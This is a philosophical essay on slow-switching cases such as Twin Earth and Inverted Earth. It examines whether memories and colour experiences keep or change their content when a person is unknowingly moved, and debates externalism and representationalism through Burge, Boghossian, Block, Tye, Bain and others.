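Tye also appealed to deference, the willingness to let others settle what one's words mean. If someone asked Nora in 2006 what she meant by "water", she would point to XYZ, and the experts she would consult all use the word for XYZ. De Sá Pereira thinks this counts heavily against the idea that her memories keep their old content. It shows which liquid she would call "water" in 2006, but it is weaker evidence about her memory of a particular glass. She might well say that she meant whatever was in that glass, and no expert on Twin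 Earth has authority over that.

The most common objection to presentist externalism is that it makes true memories become false. As a child on Earth, Nora thought that water was delicious, and for years she remembered this correctly. On this view, she now remembers having thought that XYZ was delicious, though as a child she had never tasted XYZ. Frank Hofmann and Brueckner both raised versions of this objection. Ludlow replied that no memory changes from true to false. Instead, a new memory with a new content replaces the old one, and the new memory is reliable where she now lives. His example was remembering that the liquid is wet, which is true on both planets. Kraay points out that this example is about the liquid, whereas the argument is about Nora's earlier thoughts. If she remembers having thought that XYZ was wet, she is wrong.

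Ludlow and Bernecker then suggested that memory serves to give information about the past in relation to present surroundings, rather than to record earlier contents. Kraay finds this hard to understand, because Nora learns nothing about the difference between the planets by remembering. By 1999 Ludlow accepted that such memories can be "literally false" and defended them as useful. Someone who once learned that she could drown in H2O will now believe that she can drown in XYZ, which is just as dangerous. But she would stay out of deep XYZ even if her memory were still about H2O, because she can't tell the two liquids apart. The memory's usefulness is therefore no reason to prefer either account of its content.

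Both philosophers later abandoned the view. Bernecker came to think that a change of surroundings does not affect a content already stored. In 2004 Ludlow proposed instead that a memory is an object spread out over time, with different contents at different stages.

### Memories that keep their content

Burge (1998) holds that memory normally preserves what a person thought. A causal chain connects Nora's recollection in 2006 to her thinking in 1986, and the recollection takes its content from that thinking. She is therefore remembering a thought about H2O, and Burge rejects step 3 of the memory argument. She still knows what she knew in 1986. The account is still externalist, because the content depends on her surroundings at the time she had the thought.

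Ludlow objects that a person can't preserve a content in this way if she can no longer think it. If Nora's present surroundings determine what she can think, she couldn't have a memory about H2O even if something in her brain had kept it. Kraay replies that Ludlow assumes what he needs to prove, since Burge doesn't believe that present surroundings determine every thought. The disagreement is about whether Nora has lost her old concept.

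Burge says he never thought that a person who is switched loses her old concept. In a note that Kraay quotes, he explains that he left the replacement reading out of his 1988 paper because he found it "clearly implausible". To have a concept is to have an ability, and people do not usually lose abilities by moving, especially abilities they still have a use for. Kevin Falvey also finds it hard to believe that a switch cancels everything a person's years on Earth contributed to her concepts. De Sá Pereira objects, with some justice, that such remarks are assertions rather than arguments. Kraay similarly points out that Burge's claim that memory preserves content and Ludlow's claim that earlier contents fade after a move are both empirical, and that neither philosopher offers evidence. Kraay prefers Burge's account because it does not make memory impossible for people who have switched.

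Memory can preserve old contents even if a new concept replaces the old one instead of being added alongside it. According to de Sá Pereira, Bernecker's later view is that Nora's stored contents stay the same but her old concept is gone. On this view, she can no longer recall her thought about H2O. If she tries, something comes to mind that she would express in the same words, and she mistakes it for the memory.

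Heal doubts that anyone ever completes a slow switch. On Putnam's account, samples set the standard for what a natural-kind word applies to. In the first days after her move, Nora would explain "water" by listing what she bathed in last week, what she skated on last winter and what is in the glass in front of her, and the list would contain both liquids. As the years pass, more and more of her samples are XYZ. But she still remembers baths and frozen lakes from before 1986, and it is hard to say when these stop counting. Heal concludes that Nora has confused two natural kinds, and that her memories have not switched their content.

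Other philosophers have proposed that her word comes to cover both liquids, or that there is no definite answer to what it refers to. Goldberg tentatively suggests interpreting a traveller by her present surroundings unless she has only just arrived, her reasons for a belief make sense only given the old surroundings, or she means to report a particular event that happened there. Nora's remark about gin might fall under the last exception, if by "water" she means the stuff she used to mix with it. Even then, Goldberg adds, it matters whether she would reject the Twin Earth interpretation on learning about the move.

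If replacement is right, Nora no longer has the concept she would need to say what has changed. Addition looks more promising because she has both concepts, but Boghossian argues in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* that she still can't deliberately ask whether water is "twater", the Twin Earth liquid, because she doesn't know that she has two concepts. By contrast, someone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond. If Nora happened to think that water was twater, she would take herself to have thought that water is water. Boghossian wonders whether such a person really has both concepts, but even if she does, she can't use them to ask the question that would reveal the change.

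### An invalid argument that looks valid

In 1992 Boghossian argued that someone with both concepts could also reason badly without being able to discover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* describes his example. Peter is an opera lover who once saw Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Someone later moves him unawares to Twin Earth, where he goes on listening to opera and reading interviews with a singer who is in fact Pavarotti's double. After many years there he reasons:

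1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. It was Pavarotti whom I heard singing yesterday.
3. So yesterday's singer has swum in Lake Taupo.

If Peter's memory has kept its content, his first premise is about the man on Earth and is true. His second premise comes from a concert on Twin Earth, so "Pavarotti" refers to the double there, and this premise is also true. The conclusion is false, because the singer he heard yesterday has never been in the lake that Peter remembers. Peter has equivocated by using one name for two people as if it stood for one. He would make the same mistake with "water" if he concluded that the same liquid filled his bath on Earth and fills his glass now. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) observes that such a person seems to have no shortcoming in his logical skills.

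A careful thinker can usually find an equivocation by asking herself what she means by each use of a word. When Peter asks himself this, he finds one famous tenor, with one voice and one career. Boghossian takes the example to show that if externalism is true, people cannot tell by reflection whether even a very simple argument of theirs is valid. He now presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

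- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

Each claim has critics. Boghossian reports that Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria give up the claim that Peter is rational, since they think that being rational, like being moral, can be partly a matter of luck. De Sá Pereira (2024) agrees with Faria that sound reasoning depends partly on a person's surroundings but denies that this threatens rationality. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye (2012) reject the claim that a rational person can always avoid simple fallacies. They compare Peter to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs. If the speaker used "Rudolph" for a reindeer in one sentence and for a man in the other, the argument is invalid, but the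 listener isn't irrational for accepting it. The comparison helps to clear Peter of blame. It is less helpful in showing whether he could detect his mistake, because the listener could ask the speaker whom he meant, whereas Peter is the speaker and would give the wrong answer.

Another defence of Peter is that he silently assumes that the man he remembers and the man he heard are the same. If so, he has a false belief about singers, but his reasoning is valid. Jessica Brown has worried that this leads to a regress, because Peter would need a further assumption to interpret the concepts in the first one. Ted Parent accepts the regress and thinks it harmless. Boghossian objects that Peter cannot deliberately use both concepts to think that the two men are identical, for the same reason that Nora cannot ask whether water is twater. Mikkel Gerken's defence does not need the assumption. He holds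 that Peter is exercising a competence, treating a name as having one meaning, which normally leads people to the truth.

Others deny that Peter equivocates at all. On presentist externalism, "Pavarotti" refers to the double throughout, so the argument is valid and its first premise is a false memory. De Sá Pereira regards this as a major advantage of the view, because it leaves Peter's logical abilities intact. He also argues from the logic of words like "now". If someone reasons at two o'clock that it is raining now and that he will therefore stay at home, his reasoning does not become invalid when the rain stops at six, because we evaluate the whole argument in the context in which he made it. De Sá Pereira concludes that we should evaluate Peter's argument in the context of Twin Earth, where "Pavarotti" refers to the double. But Burge can agree about the context and still hold that a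 man on Twin Earth can have a memory about someone on Earth, because the rule about contexts does not determine what the name refers to when Peter uses it to report a memory.

Burge accepts that Peter has both concepts but argues that preservative memory, as it works in reasoning, protects people from undetectable equivocation. He responds similarly to an example of Ludlow's. Suppose Nora thinks that water is wet, remembers having thought so in 1986, and concludes that she has had this thought at least twice. If the memory has kept its content, she has had two different thoughts, once each. Burge says she has misidentified what she remembers but has not made a mistake in reasoning. Kraay compares her to someone who sees Phosphorus in the morning and Hesperus in the evening and counts two stars, although both are the planet Venus.

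These philosophers disagree about whether Peter has a false memory, a false belief about who sang yesterday or an invalid argument, but none of them thinks he could find the mistake by thinking harder. In each case, he would seem to himself to be reasoning soundly from a good memory. Boghossian shows that people can also make the opposite mistake and think, on reflection, that they have two concepts when they have one. Paul learns the word "chat" from a French nanny without ever seeing the animals, and believes that all chats have tails. Later he meets a tailless Manx cat in England and concludes that not all cats have tails. On Burge's view, Paul has a single concept of a cat, because he defers to both French and English speakers, but he takes himself to have two.

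### Evidence about how people remember

Kraay's remark that the dispute rests on untested empirical claims suggests turning to psychology. Jay Richardson does this in *Slow switching and the psychology of memory*, an article in *Mind & Language*. Richardson argues that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory, and uses this research to answer Boghossian's memory argument and defend externalism. The article also proposes elements of a theory of what episodic memories (memories of particular past events) represent. Richardson expects this empirical approach to replace attempts to settle slow-switching cases by reasoning alone.

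The approach makes sense, because philosophers on both sides rely on claims about what memory does. Psychologists could find out, for example, how much of a memory people rebuild from their current knowledge when they recall it. If they rebuild most of it, presentist externalism would be more plausible. But such findings can't establish which liquid Nora is remembering without a theory of content. If she had stayed on Earth and led an outwardly identical life, the same processes would have gone on in her brain, and her memory would certainly have been about H2O. De Sá Pereira also notes that no psychologist has carried out a slow-switching experiment, in which a person moves from one environment to another without knowing it.

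De Sá Pereira offers a case from his own life. In the part of Brazil where he grew up, people believed that the "ounce" was a single species of big cat, yellow with black spots. As a boy he followed the footprints of one into the forest, and days later he heard that people had captured a "brown ounce". At university he learned that the word covers two species, jaguars and pumas. Years later he pointed to a jaguar in a zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal, but that the one he followed was entirely brown. The footprints were a puma's. De Sá Pereira thinks that he had lost no information, and that he misremembered because he was using the concept of a jaguar to report something he had experienced before he had that concept.

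The case is closer to ordinary life than Nora's, but it may show less than he thinks. He could simply have mistaken a puma for a jaguar, using concepts that meant the same throughout. Anyone who knew the two species could have worked out the mistake from what he told his son, because the brown coat did not fit a jaguar. Nora has no such clue, because everything she remembers about the taste, look and uses of H2O also fits XYZ.

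### Comparing then with now

Suppose Nora makes the comparison anyway. In 2006 she fills a glass, recalls the evening of 3 March 1986 as clearly as she can, and asks herself whether she is thinking about the same liquid as she was then.

If presentist externalism is right, both thoughts are about XYZ when Nora considers them, and she correctly finds that they agree. They agree because her memory has changed along with her concept. If Burge is right, her memory is about H2O and her present thought is about XYZ, so the two differ. But she uses the same word for both and associates them with the same taste and appearance, so she again finds that they agree. As Falvey and Owens accepted, memory can preserve her knowledge of what she thought without giving her comparative knowledge. If Bernecker's later view is right, she can't recall the old thought at all, and compares her present thought with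 something she mistakes for a memory of it. And if Heal is right, Nora has mixed up the two liquids in both thoughts, so she doesn't have one thought about H2O and another about XYZ to compare.

In each case she answers that nothing has changed. She would have given the same answer, with the same confidence, if she had spent those twenty years on Earth drinking H2O. Her answer therefore gives no one, including her, a reason to think she stayed rather than moved.

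Burge's original example included a version of this test. He imagined someone who has switched between Earth and Twin Earth for decades, then learns about the switches and has to say when they happened. She could not pick out her periods on Twin Earth by comparing her thoughts. Memories that kept their old content would help her only if someone also told her the dates. She could then think correctly, using her old concept, that the water she drank on 3 March 1986 is a different liquid from the one in her glass. If her memories had changed with her surroundings, she would have to describe the old liquid indirectly, as whatever came out of her tap that day.

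## Inverted Earth and the reply that memory changes too

Nothing looked or tasted different to Nora during her twenty years on Twin Earth, so it is not very surprising that she missed the change in what she was thinking about. A change in how things look seems much harder to miss. If ripe tomatoes now looked to her the way limes used to, she should be able to remember how they looked before and notice the difference. Ned Block relied on this expectation in an argument against representationalism. Michael Tye and William Lycan replied that a person's memories of how things looked might change too.

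In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) imagined a planet where the colours of things and the meanings of colour words are both the reverse of ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the sky there is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green, although snow is still white and coal black. The inhabitants' language sounds like English, but "red" means green and "blue" means yellow, so they correctly call their ripe green tomatoes "red".

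Suppose that Ruth, a fifteen-year-old, goes to bed on Earth. While she sleeps, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and leave her on Inverted Earth in place of her double. They also change her skin pigments so that her feet won't look the wrong colour to her. If she had a paint chip in her pocket, they would have to take it away for the same reason. At breakfast she sees a green tomato, which looks red to her through the lenses. She says "That tomato is red", and her new family agrees. Her statement is false, because by "red" she still means red, but she notices nothing wrong.

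Nora needed no lenses because H2O and XYZ affect the eyes and tongue in the same way. Red and green things affect the eyes differently, so without lenses Ruth would have exclaimed that everything had changed colour. Bartlett points out in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that something in her body would have had to change to make her say so, and an internalist could then explain the new look of things by that change. With the lenses in, her brain receives the same signals as it would have on Earth.

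Block preferred this story to an older one, the inverted spectrum. John Locke had suggested that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, although both call the violet "blue". To show that such a difference could go undetected, later philosophers imagined someone whose colours swap overnight, and who then relearns the colour words and finally forgets how things used to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this persuades few sceptics. Once the person has adapted and forgotten, nothing seems wrong to her, so perhaps her colours have swapped back. Even before she forgets, she might be misremembering. Block thought he could answer these doubts, but he designed Inverted Earth to avoid them by changing the surroundings and leaving the traveller's brain as it was.

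Human colour vision isn't symmetrical enough for the lenses to work perfectly. People can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so no swap can match the shades one to one. Block answered that there could be creatures much like us whose colour vision lacked this asymmetry. That answer seems sufficient here, since representationalists don't mean their theory to apply only to human vision.

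### Harman's case and Block's argument

Block took the idea from Gilbert Harman, who had used it in 1982 to support the opposite conclusion. Harman's example was someone living on Inverted Earth who puts on inverting lenses and adapts to them completely. When this person looks at the sky, the experience has the same physical basis as that of an ordinary person looking at the sky on Earth. But Harman held that the sky looks orange to the person on Inverted Earth and blue to the person on Earth. In his view, an experience is one of something looking blue because of the part it plays in the person's normal surroundings, not because of what it is like in itself or what is going on in the brain. Bartlett complains that Block credited Harman with the case without mentioning that Harman had meant it to illustrate representationalism.

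Block's argument compares Ruth at fifteen with Ruth at sixty-five, after fifty years on Inverted Earth:

1. At fifteen, on Earth, her experience of a ripe tomato represented it as red. At sixty-five, her experience of a ripe tomato represents it as green.
2. What it is like for her to look at a ripe tomato has not changed.
3. So two experiences can have the same phenomenal character and different contents.
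4. So phenomenal character is not the same thing as content.

A representationalist could accept all this and retreat to the weaker claim that content fixes phenomenal character without being identical to it. On this view, experiences with the same content must be alike, but experiences that are alike may differ in content. Tye and Brian McLaughlin both pointed out that Block's comparison does not threaten this claim. But Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, shows that a different comparison does. Ruth's experience of a tomato at sixty-five represents green, and so did her experience of grass on Earth. If Block is right, the two experiences are not alike, because the tomato still looks to her the way red things looked on Earth. *Inverted earth* (2009), a course handout, similarly treats the case as a challenge first to the claim that experiences with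 the same character must have the same content, and then to representationalism itself.

Block defends step 1 on externalist grounds. Red things used to cause a certain state in Ruth's visual system, but for fifty years green things have caused it instead, so it has come to represent green. In an analogy Block borrows from Martin Davies, someone who could recognise Margaret Thatcher on Earth would at first be mistaken if she called Thatcher's double on another planet "Thatcher". Eventually her judgements would be about the double, and they would be correct. The meaning of Ruth's word "red" changes in the same way, partly because she now speaks her neighbours' language.

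One might object that Ruth can't have decided to defer to a community she doesn't know she has joined, so in 1996 Block changed the story. In the new version, she knows that she has moved and that she is wearing the lenses, and she chooses to adopt the local language and concepts. She also knows that tomatoes here have the opposite colour to tomatoes on Earth. Yet when she looks at one and tries to remember how they looked at home, she still finds no difference, so ignorance of the move can't be what stops her from noticing one.

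Some externalists reject step 1. Fred Dretske thinks that an experience represents whatever the visual system evolved to detect with it. Ruth's ancestors evolved on Earth, so on his view her tomatoes will wrongly look red to her for the rest of her life. Tye later adopted a theory with the same result. If they are right, neither the content nor the character of her experience has changed, so there was no change for her to miss.

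Step 2 concerns Ruth's ability to notice a change. Lycan accused Block of assuming without argument that the brain fixes how things look. In 1994 Block denied that he needed this assumption, and said that the claim is justified by the fact "that you notice no difference" after the move. Robert Stalnaker similarly argued that if someone told Ruth she had moved to Inverted Earth, she could not say when.

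Burge had said almost exactly this about people who switch between Earth and Twin Earth, and he did not conclude that their thoughts had stayed the same. Bartlett thinks most people readily accept that Nora's thoughts changed without her noticing, but find it very hard to believe that the look of every coloured thing could change without Ruth noticing. Block's argument depends on there being a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

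### The reply from memory

Tye and Lycan each tried to explain how Ruth could miss the change, though neither was firmly committed to the claim that tomatoes would come to look different to her. Tye spent nearly twelve pages of *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000) on that claim as a "possible hard-line" defence, and Lycan left open in *Consciousness and Experience* (1996) which theory of content was right. But both thought a representationalist could accept step 1 and deny step 2.

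Suppose that tomatoes looked red to Ruth when she was fifteen and look green to her now, so that what it is like to see one has changed. To notice this, she has to compare the tomato in front of her with a memory of one on Earth. If her surroundings determine what her experiences and thoughts represent, they presumably determine what her memories represent too. She says "I remember that tomatoes used to look red", but by "red" she now means green. So she remembers them as having looked green, just as the tomato in front of her does, and she wrongly concludes that nothing has changed.

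Ruth would do no better if she relied on a vivid mental picture of a tomato in her mother's kitchen instead of words. Macpherson reports that Tye meant his claim to cover memories of this kind as well as memories of facts. The picture once represented something red and now represents something green, so according to representationalism it now has the phenomenal character that goes with green. When Ruth compares the picture with the tomato in front of her, they match in every way she could check.

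Block can't easily dismiss this, because he is an externalist about content. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, points out that Ruth would say this tomato looks the same colour as tomatoes used to look. If she means that her experiences represent the same colour, Block already has to say she is mistaken, since on his view they used to represent red and now represent green. Bain asks why Block trusts her about the phenomenal character of her earlier experiences but not about their content.

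The reply requires a particular view of memory. It extends Tye and Ludlow's presentist externalism from memories like Nora's to memories of colour. If memory preserves earlier contents, as Burge holds, Ruth's memory would still represent a red tomato while her present experience represents a green one. Nora could miss a mismatch of this kind, but a representationalist can't say that remembering red and seeing green seem alike, so Ruth ought to notice the difference at once. Other externalists can leave the dispute about memory open, but representationalists who accept step 1 need her memories to change in step with her experiences. Macpherson doubts that the memories could do so unnoticed, whether all at once or gradually.

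Tye also appealed to research on memory, which suggests that people rebuild an image when they recall it, rather than retrieve a stored copy, and that their current concepts can influence the result. Ruth's current colour concepts come from fifty years on Inverted Earth, so we should expect her to use them when she rebuilds her image of the tomatoes of her childhood.

Bartlett objects that this evidence shows only that Ruth might misremember, whereas Tye's theory implies that her comparison "must be mistaken". If the error came only from the way human memory happens to work, someone with an unusually good memory could avoid it. Bartlett imagines a traveller who gets photographic memory from a surgeon before leaving. If she noticed that tomatoes looked different and said so, a change in her body would explain her remark, and an internalist could use the same change to explain why tomatoes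 looked different.

Memory reconstruction also can't be what makes Ruth's memories wrong on Inverted Earth. Her brain is in the same state as it would have been if she had stayed on Earth, where the same process would have given her accurate memories. Tye's evidence does make it more plausible that a remembered image depends on a person's present concepts. But for Ruth's memories to be wrong, her surroundings must also have changed what those concepts refer to.

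### Who is assuming what

Block heard this reply at a conference in 1995. He thought it begged the question, and said in print that it "seems a bit pathetic". The dispute was over whether surroundings determine what an experience is like, and his opponents were defending their answer by assuming that surroundings determine what remembering an experience is like.

Lycan and Tye accused Block of begging the question too. Block trusts Ruth when she says that tomatoes look as they always did. Lycan argued that this trust assumes either that her memories have content that her surroundings can't change, or that she has some other access to how things used to look. Both assumptions are controversial. "So if I have begged the question," he wrote, "I am not alone." Lycan also insisted that he had claimed only that the content of memories depends on surroundings, which Block accepts. Bartlett finds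 this disingenuous. Facts about the content of Ruth's memories matter here only if they also determine what it is like for her to remember a tomato, and Block does not accept that they do.

Bartlett thinks the dispute became confused because nobody had made clear who was trying to prove what, and he presents Tye and Lycan with a dilemma. If they are only defending themselves, by showing that Block isn't entitled to trust Ruth's memory, then they have given no reason to believe that tomatoes look different to her now. If they are trying to show that tomatoes do look different, then Block is right that they have assumed part of what they need to prove.

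Bartlett argues that even if Tye and Lycan could prove that surroundings determine what remembering is like, they would have shown only that Ruth would not notice *if* tomatoes now looked green to her. They would still have to show that tomatoes do look green to her. Similarly, a householder who finds her burglar alarm disconnected knows why she would have heard nothing during a burglary, but she doesn't yet have a reason to think there was one.

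A defender might answer that Block made the argument, so showing where it fails is enough. Bartlett disagrees because Harman introduced Inverted Earth to make it plausible that the look of things can change without any relevant change in the body, just as Putnam used Twin Earth to make it plausible that meaning can. Many people who hear about Oscar and his double judge that their words refer to different liquids, and this is a large part of the support for externalism. But very few judge that tomatoes would come to look different to Ruth. Even Burge wrote that representationalism "has long seemed to me to resist belief". Bartlett adds that everyone in the dispute accepts that how things look depends at least partly on the body, so he thinks those who say it also depends on something else ought to give a reason.

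Bain defends the reply against the charge of begging the question. He understands Block's argument as a challenge to explain how Ruth could be so badly mistaken about her own experiences if representationalism were true. The answer may therefore assume representationalism, which together with externalism about memory implies that she misremembers. Block says that even if Ruth became convinced that her surroundings determine the content of her memories, she would have no reason to take back her claim that tomatoes look the same. Bain answers that she would have a reason if she were also a representationalist.

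Bain and Bartlett can both be right. Bain shows that Block can't infer that there is no difference from the fact that Ruth notices none, unless he has a reason to trust her memory that his opponents would accept. Bartlett shows that Block's opponents can't infer that there is a difference from the fact that she wouldn't notice one. Ruth would give the same report in either case, so her report doesn't show which is true. To show that the look of tomatoes has changed for her, representationalists need an argument that doesn't depend on what she notices.

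### Reasons that do not rely on her report

Bain's argument of this kind starts from the view that colours are real properties of objects and don't depend on anyone's mind. He imagines an undiscovered people on Earth who are like us except that their corneas have an extra millimetre that works exactly like inverting lenses. They evolved among the same colours as we did, call the same things "red" and sort shades as finely as we do. Norm, one of us, and Len, one of them, look at a red cube. The cube puts Norm's brain into the state that red things normally cause in us, and Len's into the state that green things normally cause in us.

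Bain concludes that the cube looks red to both Norm and Len. If it looked red to Norm and green to Len, at most one of them could be seeing its colour correctly, but nothing could settle which, because both are related to the colours around them in the same way. Suppose an ordinary person, Abe, briefly puts on inverting lenses. Abe's brain is in the same state as Len's, but the cube looks green to Abe. So how a colour looks depends on something besides the state of the brain.

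This partly meets Bartlett's demand for an independent reason, but it doesn't show that tomatoes would come to look different to Ruth. Dretske would agree that the cube looks red to both Norm and Len, since each is seeing as his kind evolved to see, and would still say that Ruth's experience never changes. Bain accepts this and leaves open whether her experience changes. Block could agree that both men's experiences represent the cube as red, while insisting that what it is like for them is different. Bain's case counts against Block only if one already has reason to think that phenomenal character and content go together.

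Bain thinks there is such a reason, because Block has trouble explaining how Ruth knows what her own experiences are like. Block believes that what it is like to see red may vary a good deal among people with normal vision. If "red" referred to what the experience is like, it would mean different things for different people, which Block finds very implausible. On his view, then, when Ruth says a tomato looks red, she is reporting the content of her experience. Block concludes that phenomenal character "is not expressible in English", although he allows that she can say two things look the same way to her.

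Bain contrasts this with an account of self-knowledge from Gareth Evans. To find out what colour something looks to her, Ruth asks herself what colour she would judge it to be if she had only her eyesight to go on. If the answer is red, she can say that it looks red to her. This seems close to what people actually do, but she learns from it only what her experience represents. Block therefore needs some other account of how she knows what it is like for her to see a tomato now, and how she knows that it was the same fifty years ago. His argument rests on her judgement that nothing has changed, but he hasn't explained how she makes that comparison. That doesn't prove him wrong, since people may well know things about their experiences that they can't put into words.

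### Whether she knows how the tomato looks now

In 1991 Paul Boghossian and David Velleman used cases like Ruth's to argue against the theory that the content of colour experience shifts with the surroundings. As Bain reports their argument, if the theory were true, someone in Ruth's position would wrongly judge that tomatoes look the same colour as they used to. Boghossian and Velleman thought it followed that she could not know by introspection even what colour a tomato looks to her now. They also seem to have thought that the rest of us would lack this knowledge too, since we can't rule out a switch. They found this result absurd and rejected the theory. Bain says they did little to explain why her mistake about the past should lead to ignorance about the present, so he considers several possible explanations.

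One is that Ruth's judgements about the present would be false. If her experience changed and her thoughts did not, at sixty-five she would judge that a tomato looks red when it looks green to her. Bain answers that her thoughts change too, so that when she says "It looks red", she now means that it looks green, and she is right. This resembles Burge's answer about Nora.

The answer works only if Ruth's thoughts and experiences change together, and a theory like Block's may not guarantee that. Suppose that what she means by "red" depends partly on her neighbours, but what her experiences represent does not. On an uninhabited Inverted Earth, her experiences might change while her thoughts stayed the same. If she stayed on Earth and speakers of the inverted language secretly replaced everyone around her, her thoughts might change while her experiences stayed the same. In either case, she would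 be wrong about how things look to her at that moment.

Bain therefore proposes that the content of colour experiences determines the content of colour concepts. Having the concept of red means being able to recognise red things by sight, and the concept is about whatever colour those experiences represent. Ruth's thoughts about colour would then always match her experiences. Macpherson objects that such a theory gives up the reasons that led Putnam and Burge to externalism about thought, because neighbours and experts no longer affect what a person's concepts are about. Bain replies that the theory need only apply to concepts like red, and that "water" and "arthritis" can still work as Putnam and Burge said. This seems reasonable, since someone blind from birth can defer to her doctor about arthritis but, as Bain suggests, can't get a sighted person's concept of red by deferring to anyone.

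Boghossian and Velleman may instead have thought that Ruth lacks an ability that knowledge requires. She takes her present experience of a tomato to be just like the one she had at fifteen. So perhaps she can't tell an experience of red from one of green, like the driver who can't tell barns from façades.

A parallel worry about Nora is hard to answer by blaming her memory. Jessica Brown argues that even if a water traveller does misremember her old thoughts, this gives us no reason to believe she could tell them from her new ones if she remembered them correctly. She would describe both liquids as clear, tasteless and drinkable. Even if Nora had a thought about H2O and a thought about XYZ at the same moment, she arguably couldn't tell which was which.

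Ruth is in a better position. At sixty-five she sees green tomatoes and red grass every day and can tell at a glance that they look different, so she can distinguish experiences of red from experiences of green. Bain concludes that when she fails to distinguish her present experience of a tomato from her earlier one, her memory is at fault, not her ability to discriminate. If she could have both experiences side by side, she would see the difference immediately.

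Bain can say this only because he thinks a difference in content is itself a difference in what the experiences are like. On Block's view, Ruth tells tomatoes from grass by the phenomenal character of her experiences and never directly by their content. Her old and new experiences of tomatoes would seem the same to her even side by side, although one represented red and the other green. She would then be much like Nora with respect to their content, and Boghossian and Velleman's worry would be harder for Block to answer.

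Bain's answer makes it plausible that Ruth knows how a tomato looks to her now, but it does not help her find out whether tomatoes have always looked that way. She can tell a tomato from the grass behind it as long as the two look different, and they would still look different if their colors had been swapped.

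## Whether a large change in experience has to be noticed

Block thinks there is a limit to how much change Ruth could miss, even with a poor memory. In a 1998 paper that Bain quotes, Block stated a principle he took to be necessarily true of phenomenal character: "if a change is big enough and happens fast enough, we can notice it". Swapping red and green would be a very big change. Ruth notices nothing, so Block concludes that tomatoes still look to her as they did on Earth. He does not expect her to notice the change in the content of her experience because, he wrote, content "can change purely externally".

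The principle is only that Ruth could notice such a change, so she might still miss it if she were distracted. It also does not apply to small or slow changes, and fifty years leaves time for a slow one. So it helps Block only if the look of tomatoes would have had to change quickly, or if he has some other reason to rule out a slow change.

In 1994, Block denied that his argument also needs the assumption that the brain alone fixes what experience is like. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, thinks the argument does need it, and quotes Block's remark "we can assume the supervenience of qualia on the brain" from the same page that Bartlett cites for the denial. Perhaps Block thought he could make the assumption but didn't need to. If so, his argument depends on the principle about noticing alone, and someone who doubts that principle will want a reason to accept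 it.

One possible reason to think a large change would be noticed is the *transparency* of experience, the controversial thesis that people find out what their experiences are like only by attending to the things and properties those experiences present. On this view, someone who tries to examine her experience of a tomato ends up examining the tomato's colour and shape. Speaks suggests that if this is right, certain big changes in the properties presented will be easy to notice by introspection. According to Pautz, transparency is also the starting point of the most discussed argument that surroundings help determine experience. Those of Block's opponents who accept that argument, and also think that Ruth's experience of tomatoes has gone from presenting red to presenting green, have to explain why this big change is not easy for her to notice.

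Psychologists call people's failure to notice large changes in front of their eyes *change blindness*. Macpherson considers whether this undermines Block's principle. She reports experiments by Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), whose subjects often failed to see that a scene had changed when the change coincided with a blink, an eye movement or a flicker. People also often miss an object's slow change of colour. In a related experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people watched a film of two basketball teams and counted the passes made by the team in white. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk onto the court and off again.

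Macpherson answers that people in these experiments missed changes under special conditions that need not apply to Ruth. The sky could change colour while she was looking straight at it. The finding about slow changes is harder to dismiss, but Macpherson knows of no study in which every colour in a scene was inverted, and she finds it hard to imagine anyone missing that. Her answer seems right about sudden changes. The people who missed the gorilla were busy counting, and they could have seen it if they had looked for it. The experiments give more support to the view that Ruth's experience changed too slowly for her to notice.

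### How a tomato looks halfway

Tye and Lycan both accepted that any change in how tomatoes look to Ruth would have to be gradual. Nobody wants to say that a state of her visual system switches from representing red to representing green in an instant, just because she has been on Inverted Earth a moment longer. But if the change is gradual, it is unclear what colour tomatoes look to her partway through, a problem Tye himself pressed in 2000. In Bain's example, Ruth looks at a green tomato every ten seconds from the day she arrives. The first tomato definitely looks red to her, and after fifty years the tomatoes definitely look green. At some time in between, a tomato must look neither definitely red nor definitely green.

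*Inverted earth* observes that a representationalist can't accept the natural suggestion that tomatoes look orange and then yellow to Ruth on the way from red to green. Tomatoes were red where she used to live and are green where she lives now. The story includes no yellow tomatoes, so nothing would make her experience represent yellow. If a tomato still looked yellow to her halfway through the change, its look would differ from what her experience represented, which representationalists deny can happen.

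Bill Brewer proposed in 2001 that colours gradually "seep out" of the traveller's experience, until at the midpoint she sees only black, white and shades of grey. This is hard to reconcile with the story, because the lenses keep her brain in the same states it would have been in on Earth. She still separates tomatoes from grass as quickly as ever, and she never remarks that the world has turned grey. If her experience had lost its colour, she would be overlooking a change as striking as the colour swap Brewer's proposal was meant to explain.

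Another answer is that halfway through the change, a tomato looks red-or-green. Tye objects that red and green are opposites on the circle of hues, and Macpherson objects that there is no plausible candidate for what such an experience would be like. Bain thinks that neither objection succeeds, because someone who identifies phenomenal character with content can say that an unusual content just is an unusual character. But he rejects this answer and Brewer's, because even if they fitted the midpoint, they would not describe a smooth change from beginning to end.

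Bain prefers to question whether the tomato has to look some definite colour halfway. A man who is losing his hair is for a time neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and we don't look for a third definite condition to put him in. Similarly, "looks red to Ruth" may have borderline cases. Bain means that it is unsettled whether her experience represents red at all, not that the tomato looks a shade between red and another colour. This may be because it is unsettled which causes count as typical for her. He adds that externalists already need an answer of this kind for Nora, since there must have been a time when her word was changing from referring to one liquid to referring to the other.

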